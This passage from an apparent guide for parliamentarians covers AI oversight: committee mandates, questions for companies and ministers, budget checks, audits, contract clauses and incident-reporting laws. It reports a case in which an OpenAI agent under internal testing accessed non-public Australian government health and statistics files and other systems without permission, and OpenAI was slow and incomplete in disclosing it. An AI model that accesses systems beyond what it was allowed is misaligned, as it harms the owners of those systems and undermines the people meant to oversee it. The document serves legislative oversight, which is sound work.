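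Turnover of chairs is a related problem. Naoise Ó Cearúil became chair of the Irish committee in June 2026, about halfway through its two years, according to The Irish Times' *Europe at ‘critical moment’ to regulate AI* (2026). A handover note listing every unanswered recommendation would help any new chair.

When a report gets no reply, members often start another. They should first go back to the old one, pick the two or three most important recommendations and question the minister on those alone.

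### The minimum version

The smallest arrangement that still works needs no new body and takes one meeting to set up. The communications committee passes one resolution that makes AI safety a fixed item on its agenda every two months and names two members, one from each side of the house, to lead on it. One researcher gives them half a day a week. The committee publishes a single email address for AI concerns, holds one short inquiry a year and makes no more than five recommendations.

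This arrangement works only if the committee can summon ministers, the head of research keeps that half-day free, and the chair books a hearing for day 61 in case the government hasn't replied by then. The two members must also be allowed to attend another committee's hearing and ask questions when an AI problem comes up there.

If the committee's chair refuses, a cross-party group of six to eight members can do part of the job. It needs members from both government and opposition. At the end of each meeting, one member should agree to put a written question to a named minister, and the group should publish the answers. It also needs one person to keep track of unanswered questions.

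## Questioning government and companies

A subcommittee with a good mandate can still get nothing useful from a minister or a company. Most of the tools for getting answers work in the short term, since a member can submit a written question this week and a committee can hold a hearing within about a month. Getting papers that a government would rather withhold can take much longer.

### From a written question to a summons

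The table lists the tools from lightest to strongest. The times are approximate and parliaments' rules differ, so a clerk should check each row against the country's standing orders and laws.

| Tool | Time to a result | What it can compel | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | Days to weeks | A reply from a minister | The reply may be empty, and companies owe none |
| Urgent debate | One or two days | A minister's presence in the chamber | No papers or figures |
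| Letter to a company | Two to four weeks | Nothing | The company may ignore it |
| Hearing | Three to six weeks | Usually the attendance of ministers and officials | Many committees can only invite companies |
| Order for documents | Weeks to months | Papers that the government holds | The government may claim secrecy |
| Summons | Weeks | Attendance or papers from a named person, with a penalty for refusing | The border |

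An urgent debate is useful when something has gone wrong and the government has kept quiet, because ministers then have to agree on one account and give it in public. A committee's letter has the least formal power of these tools, but it can be sent to a company anywhere in the world, and the committee can publish the letter and report any failure to reply. An order for documents suits AI well because a ministry that uses an AI system should hold the contract, the error reports and its emails with the supplier, and people write more frankly in emails than they speak at hearings.

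A summons works on a company with offices and contracts in the country. In September, a US House committee voted to subpoena Oracle over a $27 billion health records contract for veterans (Will, 2026, *House committee votes to subpoena Oracle after fiery hearing*). Oracle's chief executive had told Congress four years earlier that the company would not raise costs, so members could quote that promise.

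A parliament usually cannot force an executive who is abroad to appear. Its authority ends at the border, and the treaties under which countries help each other collect evidence mostly cover court cases. Nobody in the executive's own country will enforce the summons, so ignoring it risks little more than trouble on a later visit. A Canadian committee summoned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg in 2019, and neither came.

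A committee can instead summon the director of the company's local subsidiary, if there is one, or get the documents through the ministry that buys the product. It also has leverage if the company wants something from the country, such as a site for a data centre or a change in the law. That leverage probably did more than any legal power to bring a senior OpenAI executive to Sydney in October 2026.

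### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was supposed to be researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

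Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing old test runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. After a weekend, the agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI safety institute heard of it nine days after the email.

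Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and promised that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| The agent gets in; OpenAI's security team records it | up to 54 |
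| OpenAI knows; it emails the agency | at least 29 |
| The email arrives; the prime minister's office knows | 9 |
| The prime minister's office knows; the public knows | about 5 |
| Total | 97 |

OpenAI's decision to wait drew most of the anger, but it accounts for about a third of the 97 days. More than half passed before anyone at the company noticed the problem. A reporting deadline would not shorten that period, because the deadline runs only from when somebody finds the problem. A committee therefore has to ask how a company would detect a problem, as well as how quickly it would report one.

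### Two inquiries and one witness

Two parliamentary inquiries were already under way. One, in the Senate, was examining how AI and data centres affect communities, industries, water and energy. Its chair, Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens, sent written requests for the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to appear in Canberra on 1 October, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Both companies declined, pointing out that the request had arrived only late the week before.

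The other inquiry was the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which parliament had set up on 20 August. It had not asked for either chief executive, as Stan (2026) reports in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*. OpenAI sent that committee its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The complaint about short notice had some merit, but Kwon was in Sydney five days after the hearing that OpenAI had missed. A company can choose which inquiry to face when two cover the same event.

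OpenAI apologised in a blog post a week before Kwon appeared. It named websites linked to four public bodies, including a state crime statistics bureau and a state health department, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

Information Age reported that, at the hearing on 6 October, Kwon admitted OpenAI should have told the people affected much sooner. It had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had reached data in at least five federal and state websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that, according to Kwon, ministers heard nothing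 directly because people at OpenAI had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts.

Kwon also committed OpenAI to notifying people at once, even with partial information. The company had already tried this practice once, when it told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. He said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and that an alarm would now go off if a model in training used the internet in a way it shouldn't. He also backed mandatory incident reporting.

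Altman did not appear before the committee. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, thought his absence kept the apology from getting full public attention, though Kwon was senior enough to make promises. More important for the committee's work, the reported answer referred to "people" at OpenAI without identifying who had decided to wait. Kwon said the share of computing power for keeping models under control had "substantially increased" to a low double-digit percentage, but the reports give no starting figure. The count of breaches was provisional because OpenAI was still searching for more.

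Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing by video link that the company had looked through hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. That is a much better answer than "we are not aware of any" because members learn how thoroughly the company looked, although the company did the check itself.

### What came out by December

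On 12 October the committee sent Albanese a letter of early advice. It called for independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, and for security agencies to get early access to new models trained in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). One member, the independent senator David Pocock, then complained that an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up the draft. AAP, the news agency behind The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026), saw the mark-up, which included the comment "fine" beside some passages. The chair and co-chair, from government and opposition, insisted that the committee was independent. They may be right, but a committee that checks the government should show it draft advice only to correct facts.

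On 10 November the government announced a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. Companies with frontier AI would have to maintain security controls, identify and manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there was no draft law, no start date and no threshold for which companies the rules would cover. The government was already preparing AI laws for 2027, so the breach and the committee probably made the plan tougher rather than creating it.

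On 23 November, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. They include details no company witness could have given the committee, such as the unread email and staff's worry that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. But they came out nearly seven weeks after Kwon's hearing and one week before the committee's final report was due. Members would have done better to request the papers as soon as Albanese spoke, then question officials after reading them.

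The committee made 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman, its report suggests that outside evaluators should have "employee-like access" to a frontier developer's systems, and that developers training models abroad could meet the same requirements through the network of AI safety institutes.

### Washington, London and Ouagadougou

Members without any formal power can still get a company to respond on the record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models. On 10 August, more than two dozen members of the US House sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter with 23 numbered questions and a two-week deadline (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied a week late and mostly pointed to material it had already published.

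Two days later Greg Casar, the congressman who had led the first letter, wrote again. Casar (2026) lists nine points OpenAI had not answered and sets a new deadline of 15 September for full answers. The first is how many times OpenAI's models had got onto the internet without permission. Casar notes that a footnote in the company's reply acknowledged earlier activities in May and June but did not describe or count them. When OpenAI sent that reply on 31 August, its security team had known of the Medicare breach for at least 19 days, and Australia would not hear of it for another ten days. Readers of the footnote could not have known whether it covered the Medicare breach. Casar was still right to ask for the number, and OpenAI's failure to give it was a reason to keep asking.

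The UK House of Commons business committee learned more from its hearings by calling former employees of AI companies. Developers assured members that they would not release unsafe models, but the former employees gave members reason to doubt this. They described commercial pressure, and contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from speaking up, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee concluded that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it, and that outside evaluators have no guaranteed access.

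These are rich countries that AI companies care about. A parliament in a small or poor country will more often have to work through its own ministers, as Burkina Faso's assembly did when it had the digital minister explain the country's problems with AI. It can also write to companies jointly with neighbouring parliaments, since five countries are harder to ignore than one.

### Questions for a company

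Five questions are enough for a letter or a one-hour hearing. The 23 questions from Washington had dozens of parts, and a company answering that many can hide that it skipped one.

| Question | An answer worth having | If the answer is vague, ask |
|---|---|---|
| How many times has one of your models or agents entered a system in this country without permission, in testing or in use? | A number, with dates and the organisations affected | Which records did you search, and back to what date? |
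| How many hours after you first suspect an incident here will you tell the victim and the government? | A number of hours | How long did the last three notifications take? |
| Which tests did you run on the version now in use here, and who outside the company checked them? | The reports, or a list of them with dates | Which result would have stopped the release? |
| Who can shut a model down, and how long does that take? | A job title and a time | When did that person last rehearse it? |
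| Whom does an official here call at night? | A name and a number that works | What can that person order without asking head office? |

The first question includes testing because the Medicare breach happened during a test of a model that was not on sale. If members ask only about products on sale, a company can truthfully leave out such a case.

Members can add a sixth question if they suspect a problem inside the company: "Does any contract stop your staff or former staff from speaking to this committee?" If the company says no, its staff can quote that answer.

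### Questions for a minister

The minister can't answer for a foreign company's training methods, but does answer for what the state will do when a warning arrives.

1. If a company found tonight that its agent had entered a government system, which address should it write to, and who reads that inbox on a Saturday?
2. How long would it take for your own office to hear? Which official decides?
3. Who can disconnect a public system from its supplier at three in the morning without waiting for you?
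4. Which public services would stop if one supplier withdrew its model, and what would staff do for the first two weeks?
5. How many AI incidents has the government learned of in the past year, and how many did it find for itself?

The fourth question overlaps with the study on dependence on foreign models that the hypothetical parliament has commissioned. Members can compare the minister's answer with the study, or use the answer in the meantime if the study is late.

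A committee can test the answer to the first question at no cost. The clerk can send a message marked as an exercise to the official address on a Friday evening, with the knowledge of the head of the cybersecurity team, and record when a person replies. In Australia, the equivalent reply took a day and a half on working days.

### Following up an evasive answer

Kwon's reply about computing power is an example of an answer that seems to give a figure but doesn't. A member who gets such an answer should first ask for the missing details, which here are the percentage, what it is a percentage of, and what it was a year ago. If the witness doesn't know, the member can ask whether it is more than 10%, or more than 15%. The member should then ask who does know and by what date that person will write to the committee. The chair then reads the promise back so that it goes into the transcript.

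A line of questioning takes several minutes to complete. If seven members each get eight minutes in an hour's hearing, few will finish theirs. It works better if three members take 18 minutes each and the others pass them notes.

The written follow-up matters more than the hearing. Suppose the chair of the hypothetical parliament's communications committee sends the five questions to the foreign supplier of the benefits software and gives it 15 working days to reply. On the last day, the supplier sends two pages about its commitment to responsible AI, which name a contact in a regional office and mention "extensive testing". The clerk copies each question into a table beside the exact words that answer it, and finds that the supplier answered one question fully, one partly and three not at all. The committee sends the table to the supplier that afternoon and gives it ten working days to respond.

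On the same day, the chair asks the welfare minister to get the test reports and error logs from the supplier. If nothing arrives, the committee summons the minister, who must either produce the reports or admit that the ministry is judging people's claims with software it has never seen tested. The exchange takes five weeks before the hearing and perhaps three days of staff time. At the end, the clerk publishes the table, including the blank entries.

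### Secrecy and protected witnesses

Publishing some evidence would help attackers. After the Medicare breach, it was dangerous to reveal how the agent got in until the agency had closed the gap, but the dates on which people learned of the breach were harmless from the start. Redactions should therefore remove methods and weak points from published documents but keep dates, job titles and decisions. Each redaction needs a stated reason and a review date.

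A ministry shouldn't be the only one to decide which of its papers stay secret. In New South Wales, the upper house can send disputed papers to an independent legal arbiter, usually a retired judge. A small parliament could hire an arbiter for a day or two when it needs one.

Ministers also use secret reports selectively. The Australian government published the 18 recommendations of its review of the breach but withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The defence minister then told reporters that the report "makes clear" how good the country's cyber protections are, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. When a minister relies on a secret report in public, the committee should ask for the relevant passage, or for a closed session where members can read the rest.

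Members usually can't repeat what they hear in closed sessions, and a minister may offer a private briefing for that reason. The committee should hold its public session first, so that members remain free to use what they learned there, and agree on a short public summary before the closed session begins.

Companies want secrecy partly because they fear punishment. Companies must give certain authorities information about possible unauthorised activity, and the Australian committee proposed that regulators should not be able to use that information to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. The government's November plan left this proposal out. The proposal makes sense for near misses, which a company that fears penalties will report late or vaguely. It is riskier for serious harm, because a company could report quickly just to keep the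 worst evidence out of a case, and a regulator with few investigators might never obtain that evidence independently.

Committees should take practical steps to protect whistleblowers, not just promise to. In many parliaments nobody can sue a witness over evidence given to a committee, but that protection may not cover a witness abroad or stop an employer from withholding pay. The clerk should check the law before the witness says anything sensitive. Only the clerk and the chair should know the witness's name, and the witness should write from a private device to an address outside the government's network. A witness inside the country may prefer a summons, since an employee who had to attend is harder to blame than one who volunteered. Former staff can be bitter or out of date, so the committee should use what they say to decide which documents to request, and rely on the documents.

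### Hearings that achieve little

The clerk can measure grandstanding after a hearing by counting the answers that contained a number, a date or a name. If there were fewer than five in an hour, members were probably making speeches.

A friendly hearing can waste as much time. Near the end of Kwon's evidence, an opposition member asked him for a 60-second pitch on why Australians should welcome AI. In The Point's *AI Select Committee*, Darcie Newland of the Working with Women Alliance accuses the committee of letting companies advertise freely, and of neglecting harms such as faked sexual images while it worried about systems escaping control. The first criticism is fair for that exchange. The second is weaker, because the breach that brought Kwon to Sydney had already happened. But a committee that meets only after dramatic incidents will miss harms that happen to one person at a time.

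A hearing can fail if the company sends a junior witness, such as a local sales manager who can only promise to pass questions on to head office. The invitation should therefore describe the required role, for example "the person who can order a model to be shut down", and give at least three weeks' notice so that scheduling is not an excuse. For technical questions, the person in that role may be more useful than the chief executive. If the company still sends someone without authority, the chair can take ten minutes to record what the witness can't answer, close the session and set a new date.

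The worst sign after a hearing is that nobody followed up in writing. A promise made at a hearing has little value unless somebody asks about it on the day it is due.

### The minimum version

At minimum, a legislature needs one letter, one written question and a one-hour hearing with a minister. This takes a researcher about four days. The letter contains the five questions and goes to the supplier of the service that worries members most. In the written question, members ask the minister which address receives AI incident reports and who reads them outside office hours. Members send both on the same day and hold the hearing six weeks later.

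The committee needs the power to make the minister attend, because the other two steps get their force from it. The chair has to book the hearing before sending the letter, so that a late reply doesn't delay the hearing. The clerk must publish the letter, the reply and the list of unanswered questions, and put each promised date in the committee's calendar. If the committee can't make ministers attend, members can submit the unanswered questions to the minister one at a time as written questions, and ask for an urgent debate if an incident occurs while they are waiting.

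## Checking budgets and audits

If a minister can't say who reads incident reports at weekends, there may be no money for weekend staff. Parliament can check this without a new law, because it votes on that money every year. One researcher can check the budgets of the main bodies in a week or two, so this can be done in the short term. An audit of the AI that the government uses takes about a year, and getting the government to act on the findings takes longer.

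### Questions for the budget debate

Three public bodies matter most: the regulator that supervises AI in practice, often the data protection authority; the national cybersecurity team; and the AI safety institute, if the country has one. About four weeks before the budget vote, the committee should send each of them the same questions:

- How much did you receive last year, and how much of it did you spend?
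- How much will you receive this year, and does any announced total cover several years?
- How many technical posts does that pay for, and how many have someone in them today?
- Which duties does the law give you, and how many hours did each take last year?
- Which duty did you neglect for lack of people?

Some parliaments can respond to the answers by moving money between bodies, while others can only cut a budget line or accept the whole budget. Members can use even a weak power to force a debate. In Singapore, they propose cutting a ministry's budget by a token $100 and attach the topic they want the minister to address. The Parliament of Singapore's *Order Paper Supplement* (2025) lists such a cut to the prime minister's office, under which one member raised rules on AI's carbon emissions.

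AI safety institutes vary widely in size. Britain's AI Security Institute gets £66 million for 2025–26 and then £60 million a year until 2029–30 under the science ministry's research plans (DSIT, 2025). According to the ministry's annual report for 2025–26, the institute has more than 100 technical staff, who have tested over 30 advanced models. Canada's 2024 budget promised its institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. Australia announced A$29.9 million for its institute in late 2025.

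The British funding falls by 9% after the first year and then stays flat, although according to a note it should maintain current operations. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026–27. Members could ask about the fall, and the ministry should have to explain it. There may be a good reason, such as a one-off purchase in the first year.

Legislators in poorer countries need to ask different questions about a regulator, because its posts may have been created but not filled. Brazil created 200 specialist posts at its data protection authority in September 2025. The authority has to fill them by public competition, so Brazilian legislators should ask every year how many have been filled.

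### Comparing duties with staff

In the hypothetical parliament's country, the data protection authority has a budget for three technical posts, one of which is vacant. The researcher asks the authority how many cases it expects this year under existing law and how long a typical case took last year. A full-time post provides about 1,500 working hours a year.

| Duty in law | Cases a year | Hours each | Total hours |
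|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate complaints about automated decisions | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Inspect systems already in use | 12 | 150 | 1,800 |
| Review new systems before they handle personal data | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Follow up data breaches | 60 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Advise ministries | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Total | | | 7,500 |

The authority needs five people to carry out its duties but is three short. The budget doesn't fund two of the missing posts, and the third is funded but vacant. The finance minister can provide money for the two unfunded posts, but the vacancy may have more to do with pay or slow recruitment.

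The estimates are rough, and the authority has a reason to exaggerate them. But even if the true total were a third lower, the duties would still take 5,000 hours, more than three full-time staff could work.

The authority's two employees have 3,000 hours between them, and handling complaints alone would take up all that time. The authority will probably stop inspecting, because only complainants will phone to ask about progress. Inspections are the work most likely to reveal a fault before it harms thousands of people.

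The legislature can give the authority more money, or the authority can combine cases. If 100 of the complaints concern the welfare ministry's benefits software, the authority can inspect the software once, in 150 hours, instead of spending 1,000 hours on separate investigations, which saves more than half a post.

The same arithmetic applies to the cybersecurity team of five. A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes nearly six full-time staff, more than the team has even if it dropped all its other work. An on-call rota, in which each member keeps the emergency phone one week in five, costs far less and would have somebody awake within minutes. The committee should ask for the rota this year and debate a larger team later.

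### Auditing the government's own AI

A national audit office checks public spending for parliament. In a performance audit it also examines whether a programme works and follows the rules. Auditors can usually demand contracts, records and interviews that a committee would struggle to get.

Norway's audit office published the best-documented example in 2024. Its auditors surveyed about 200 state bodies, collected details of almost 200 AI systems, and closely examined four, in the tax administration, the labour inspectorate, the state pension fund and a hospital. Fewer than half of the bodies had any experience with AI, and more than half of the systems used only simple models. Stortinget's *Riksrevisjonens undersøkelse av bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten*, the parliamentary committee's report on the audit, sets out these findings.

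The findings most relevant to safety came from the closer look at four projects. None of the project teams had analysed whether its system worked equally well for different groups of people. They assumed their systems treated everyone equally because everyone went through the same calculation and a person made the final decision. The auditors replied that a system can discriminate even if it only advises. State bodies' risk guidelines also contained little about deliberate manipulation of a system's inputs or accuracy that drifts over time.

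These findings were a small part of the audit's conclusions. The overall criticism in the National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* was that the digital ministry had done too little to help state bodies use AI's potential and adopt it responsibly. A parliament worried about safety should therefore suggest that auditors examine which government systems could seriously harm people, when someone last tested each one, and who would notice a failure. Audit offices normally choose their own subjects, but most will listen to a committee's suggestions.

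A small audit office can use an existing method. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK have developed a framework for auditing machine-learning systems, with an accompanying spreadsheet. The National Audit Office of Norway's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* also draws on a Dutch framework that covers simpler algorithms, which may suit a country where most government "AI" consists of fixed rules. Dutch auditors had used the Dutch framework on nine government algorithms by 2022. In October 2024 they counted 433 AI systems across 70 public bodies, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024). A similar count is an inexpensive first audit for an office with no AI specialists.

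### What four governments did next

| Report | Main finding | Main recommendation | Government's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, national audit, 2024 | Little and uneven use of AI, with patchy safeguards | Stronger coordination, clearer rules and practical guidance on ethics | The minister agreed and promised follow-up |
| Singapore, Estimates Committee, November 2024 | Room for improvement in support for training AI workers | Improve that support and strengthen the research pipeline | None recorded in the IPU's tracker |
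| Australia, public accounts committee, February 2025 | Inconsistent use and too little openness | Consider binding rules within 12 months and create a permanent AI committee | None listed by October 2025 |
| UK, Public Accounts Committee, March 2025 | Old IT, poor data and slow progress on transparency | Fund repairs, improve transparency and plan for skills | Agreed to every recommendation, with dates |

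The Norwegian committee's members, from eight parties ranging from the Greens to the Progress Party, unanimously endorsed the auditors' conclusions and recommendations in November 2024. But parliament's formal decision only attached the audit to the record, so it did not instruct the government to do what it had promised. The share of state bodies using AI has since reached 70%, up from 34% in autumn 2023, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år*. This increase doesn't show whether they now test their systems properly, and the spread of chatbots explains it at least as well as the audit does. Stortinget notes that the auditors normally return after three years, which would be late 2027.

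The UK offers the best evidence that a committee has to keep following up after a government accepts its recommendations. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) built on an earlier study by the national audit office. An estimated 28% of central government's IT systems were out of date, and about a third of the 72 riskiest had no funding for repairs, according to Futurescot's *Poor quality data and legacy IT systems present significant challenges*. In June 2025 the government agreed to all 13 parts of the recommendations and set a target date for each, as HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025) shows. Less than a year later it had postponed five of those dates by at least six months, including the one for a plan on buying AI, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

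Members could see the delays because every recommendation had a date. The committee also got officials who approve large digital purchases to check whether an AI project complies with the government's transparency standard, which they now do. Because this check happens before the money is approved, it should be harder to ignore than a guideline.

Australia's committee asked for much more. The Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* includes a permanent joint committee that would have to approve government rules on AI and appointments connected with it. Eight months after the report, the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *Government Response* page still listed no reply. The AI committee that questioned OpenAI in October 2026 was only temporary. A power to approve rules also has a drawback, because members who approved a rule will find it awkward to criticise it after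 it fails. The more modest recommendation to add questions on AI use and training to the annual survey of public servants deserves copying, since most governments have some staff survey and a few more questions cost almost nothing.

Singapore's Estimates Committee, with eight members from the governing party and one from the opposition, held three meetings in 2024 on a care programme for the elderly, the financing of public agencies and the national AI strategy (The New Paper, *Govt urged to exercise prudence amid increased spending*, 2024). One meeting per subject is very little. The recommendations IPU describes cover jobs and research, so the review is a model for checking an AI strategy's value for money but not its safety.

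### Conditions in contracts

The state's contracts are where parliament can get safety conditions without regulating anyone. Parliament doesn't sign the contracts, but it can press the finance ministry to refuse money for any AI system whose contract lacks certain terms, much as British officials now check for transparency. The hypothetical parliament could ask for these:

1. **Model disclosure.** The supplier names the model and version inside the product and the company that made it. It gives 30 days' notice of any change and lets the ministry test the new version first.
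2. **Incident notice.** The supplier reports a suspected incident within 48 hours, even with partial information, to an address that somebody reads every day. This includes serious incidents at other customers who use the same model.
3. **Records.** The supplier keeps logs for three years, and the audit office can read them.
4. **Exit.** The supplier returns the state's data in a usable format and keeps the service running for six months after either side ends the contract.

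Local suppliers often resell a foreign model and may not know when its developer changes it. The disclosure term should therefore require suppliers to get the same notice from the developer. A developer with millions of customers may refuse, in which case the ministry can ask to stay on a fixed version or sign for one year instead of five.

The six months in the exit term are based on the benefits software. The ministry handles 400 claims a day, and its staff can check 150 by hand. At 15 claims per person, it has ten checkers and would need 17 more to work without the software. It can't recruit and train 17 people in a month, so with a shorter exit period the minister would have little choice but to renew the contract, even if the software had performed badly.

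Contract terms bind only companies that sell to the state. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal wasn't working for the agency that runs it, so no incident clause would have applied. A law is needed to cover such cases. Existing contracts keep their old terms until renewal, so the clerk should ask each ministry for its renewal dates.

### What money and audits can't do

A committee may win two new posts for the regulator and find them still empty a year later, because banks and AI companies pay more and a small country may have only a few dozen people with the right skills. Even in the UK, digital, data and cyber staff make up about 5% of the civil service, against a goal of 10% by 2030, according to Mian (2026). Mian, the science ministry's senior official, also told the committee's chair that the government has no clear forecast of its demand for AI skills. A poor country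 can share one specialist between the regulator, the cybersecurity team and the audit office, or borrow one from a university for two days a week. A shared specialist should not audit a system that they helped to approve.

Ministries can also spend money on something other than its intended purpose. The UK's Government Digital Service and Treasury now monitor ministries to stop them diverting funds for IT repairs, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). In AI budgets, a broad label is an easier way to hide a lack of safety spending. A line called "AI" may pay for start-up grants and a conference but no testing, so members should ask for the safety share separately.

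Audits examine past use, so they can miss recent changes. The Norwegian audit covered 2018 to 2023 and left out off-the-shelf tools such as ChatGPT unless a state body had adapted them, just as their use was growing quickly. Auditors can't determine whether the next model a ministry installs will be safe, but they can show that it never tested the last one, which is good reason to delay the next purchase until the ministry does its testing. Where a system could do serious harm, the committee should ask for a short check every year instead of a thorough one every five years.

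### The minimum version

The smallest workable version of these checks takes one researcher about five days. The researcher sends the budget questions to the regulator and the cybersecurity team, and draws up the table of duties and hours for one of the two. The committee uses an hour of an already scheduled budget hearing. The chair then writes to ask the head of the audit office to include AI questions in an audit the office already plans, such as its next review of the welfare ministry.

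The committee needs the budget figures before the vote, with filled posts shown separately from funded ones. Auditors need a legal right to see contracts and logs, including those a supplier calls confidential. If the government accepts a recommendation without giving a date for carrying it out, the committee should set one and put the recommendation on the agenda for the next budget hearing, when the minister will be asking for money again.

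## What to legislate first

Parliament has to pass a law to bind companies that don't sell to the state. It can pass the smallest useful laws in the short term, but a broad AI act can take most of a five-year term and may never pass.

### Seven kinds of law, easiest first

The times below run from first draft to final vote and are rough estimates for the hypothetical parliament.

| Law | Time | New regulator? | What it misses |
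|---|---|---|---|
| Reword existing offences | 3 to 6 months | No | Malfunctions, where nobody intended harm |
| Give existing regulators powers over AI | 6 to 12 months | No, but they need staff | Dangers outside every regulator's field |
| Duty to report AI incidents | 9 to 15 months | No, an existing team can take the reports | Incidents that nobody notices |
| Local representative for foreign providers | No extra time if in the same bill | No | Companies that leave the market instead |
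| Safety plans from frontier developers | 12 to 18 months | A small office | Developers below the size threshold |
| Licences for frontier AI | 2 to 3 years | Yes, with specialists | Open-weight models already in circulation |
| Comprehensive act based on levels of risk | 2 to 5 years | Usually | Risks that appear after the drafting |

Before choosing anything in the last three rows, the clerk should check who may create a public body. In Brazil only the president can, so senators had to rewrite their AI bill to permit a new supervisory system instead of creating one.

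### Rewording offences

Jamaica's House of Representatives passed amendments to the country's cybercrime law in February 2026. Some members worried that the text never mentioned AI or deepfakes, but IPU reports that they settled on technology-neutral wording, which defines an offence by what a person does rather than the tool used. The Senate passed the amendments on 1 May, according to the Jamaica Information Service's *Senator Passes Cybercrimes (Amendment) Act* (2026). One change replaced "sending to another person" with "publishing", which should also cover someone who posts a faked intimate picture on a public page.

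Neutral wording makes a prosecutor's job easier. A law against "AI-generated" images requires the prosecutor to prove which software made the picture, while Jamaica's wording requires proof only that the accused published it without consent.

The hypothetical parliament could close the gap in its law on cloned voices with one sentence: "It is an offence to send or publish a recording, image or message that falsely appears to come from or show a real person, without that person's consent and with intent to obtain money, cause serious distress or mislead voters about how or when to vote." The intent requirement excludes satire.

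Kenya has made two mistakes in this area. Its 2026 AI bill would have punished deepfakes that cause harm or defamation without defining either term, and critics feared that officials would use it against satire and dissent, according to HapaKenya's *Kenya’s proposed AI Bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026). An earlier amendment to the cybercrime law let a state committee block websites without court approval. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the High Court struck down that power in July 2026. A bill meant to update an offence should not also give officials new powers.

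Amending an offence is only a start. Two months after Jamaica's vote, opposition spokesperson Denise Daley called for a stronger response to AI-enabled abuse, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Daley calls for stronger laws to combat cyberbullying and AI-enabled abuse* (2026).

### Powers for existing regulators

Malfunctions are a matter for regulators, most of which lack the powers to deal with AI. A short bill can add the same clause to each regulator's act, letting the regulator demand test results and logs from anyone who supplies or uses an AI system in its field, test the system, and suspend it for up to 30 days. Given the Kenyan ruling, legislatures would be wise to have a judge confirm any suspension within a few days.

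This avoids one of industry's objections to Kenya's bill, which proposed an AI commissioner, an AI authority and an advisory council although Kenya already had a data protection commissioner and a communications authority. The weak point is money, because the hypothetical country's data protection authority is already three people short. Each new power needs a line in the budget, or the authority will use it only after a scandal.

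### How an incident-reporting duty works

A law that creates a reporting duty has to specify who reports, which events count, how fast, to whom, and what happens to the person or company that reports. California and New York have passed laws that specify these things for frontier developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident occurred |
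| Deadline if lives are at risk | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or the police or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
| Can the public request it? | No | No |
| What legislators see | An anonymised yearly report from January 2027, and any single reports that officials pass on | An anonymised yearly report from January 2028 |

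When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. If it starts at discovery, a company can delay it for weeks by saying it is still "establishing the facts." The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) instead starts the 72 hours once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer can correct the report later, and members of the public can report incidents too.

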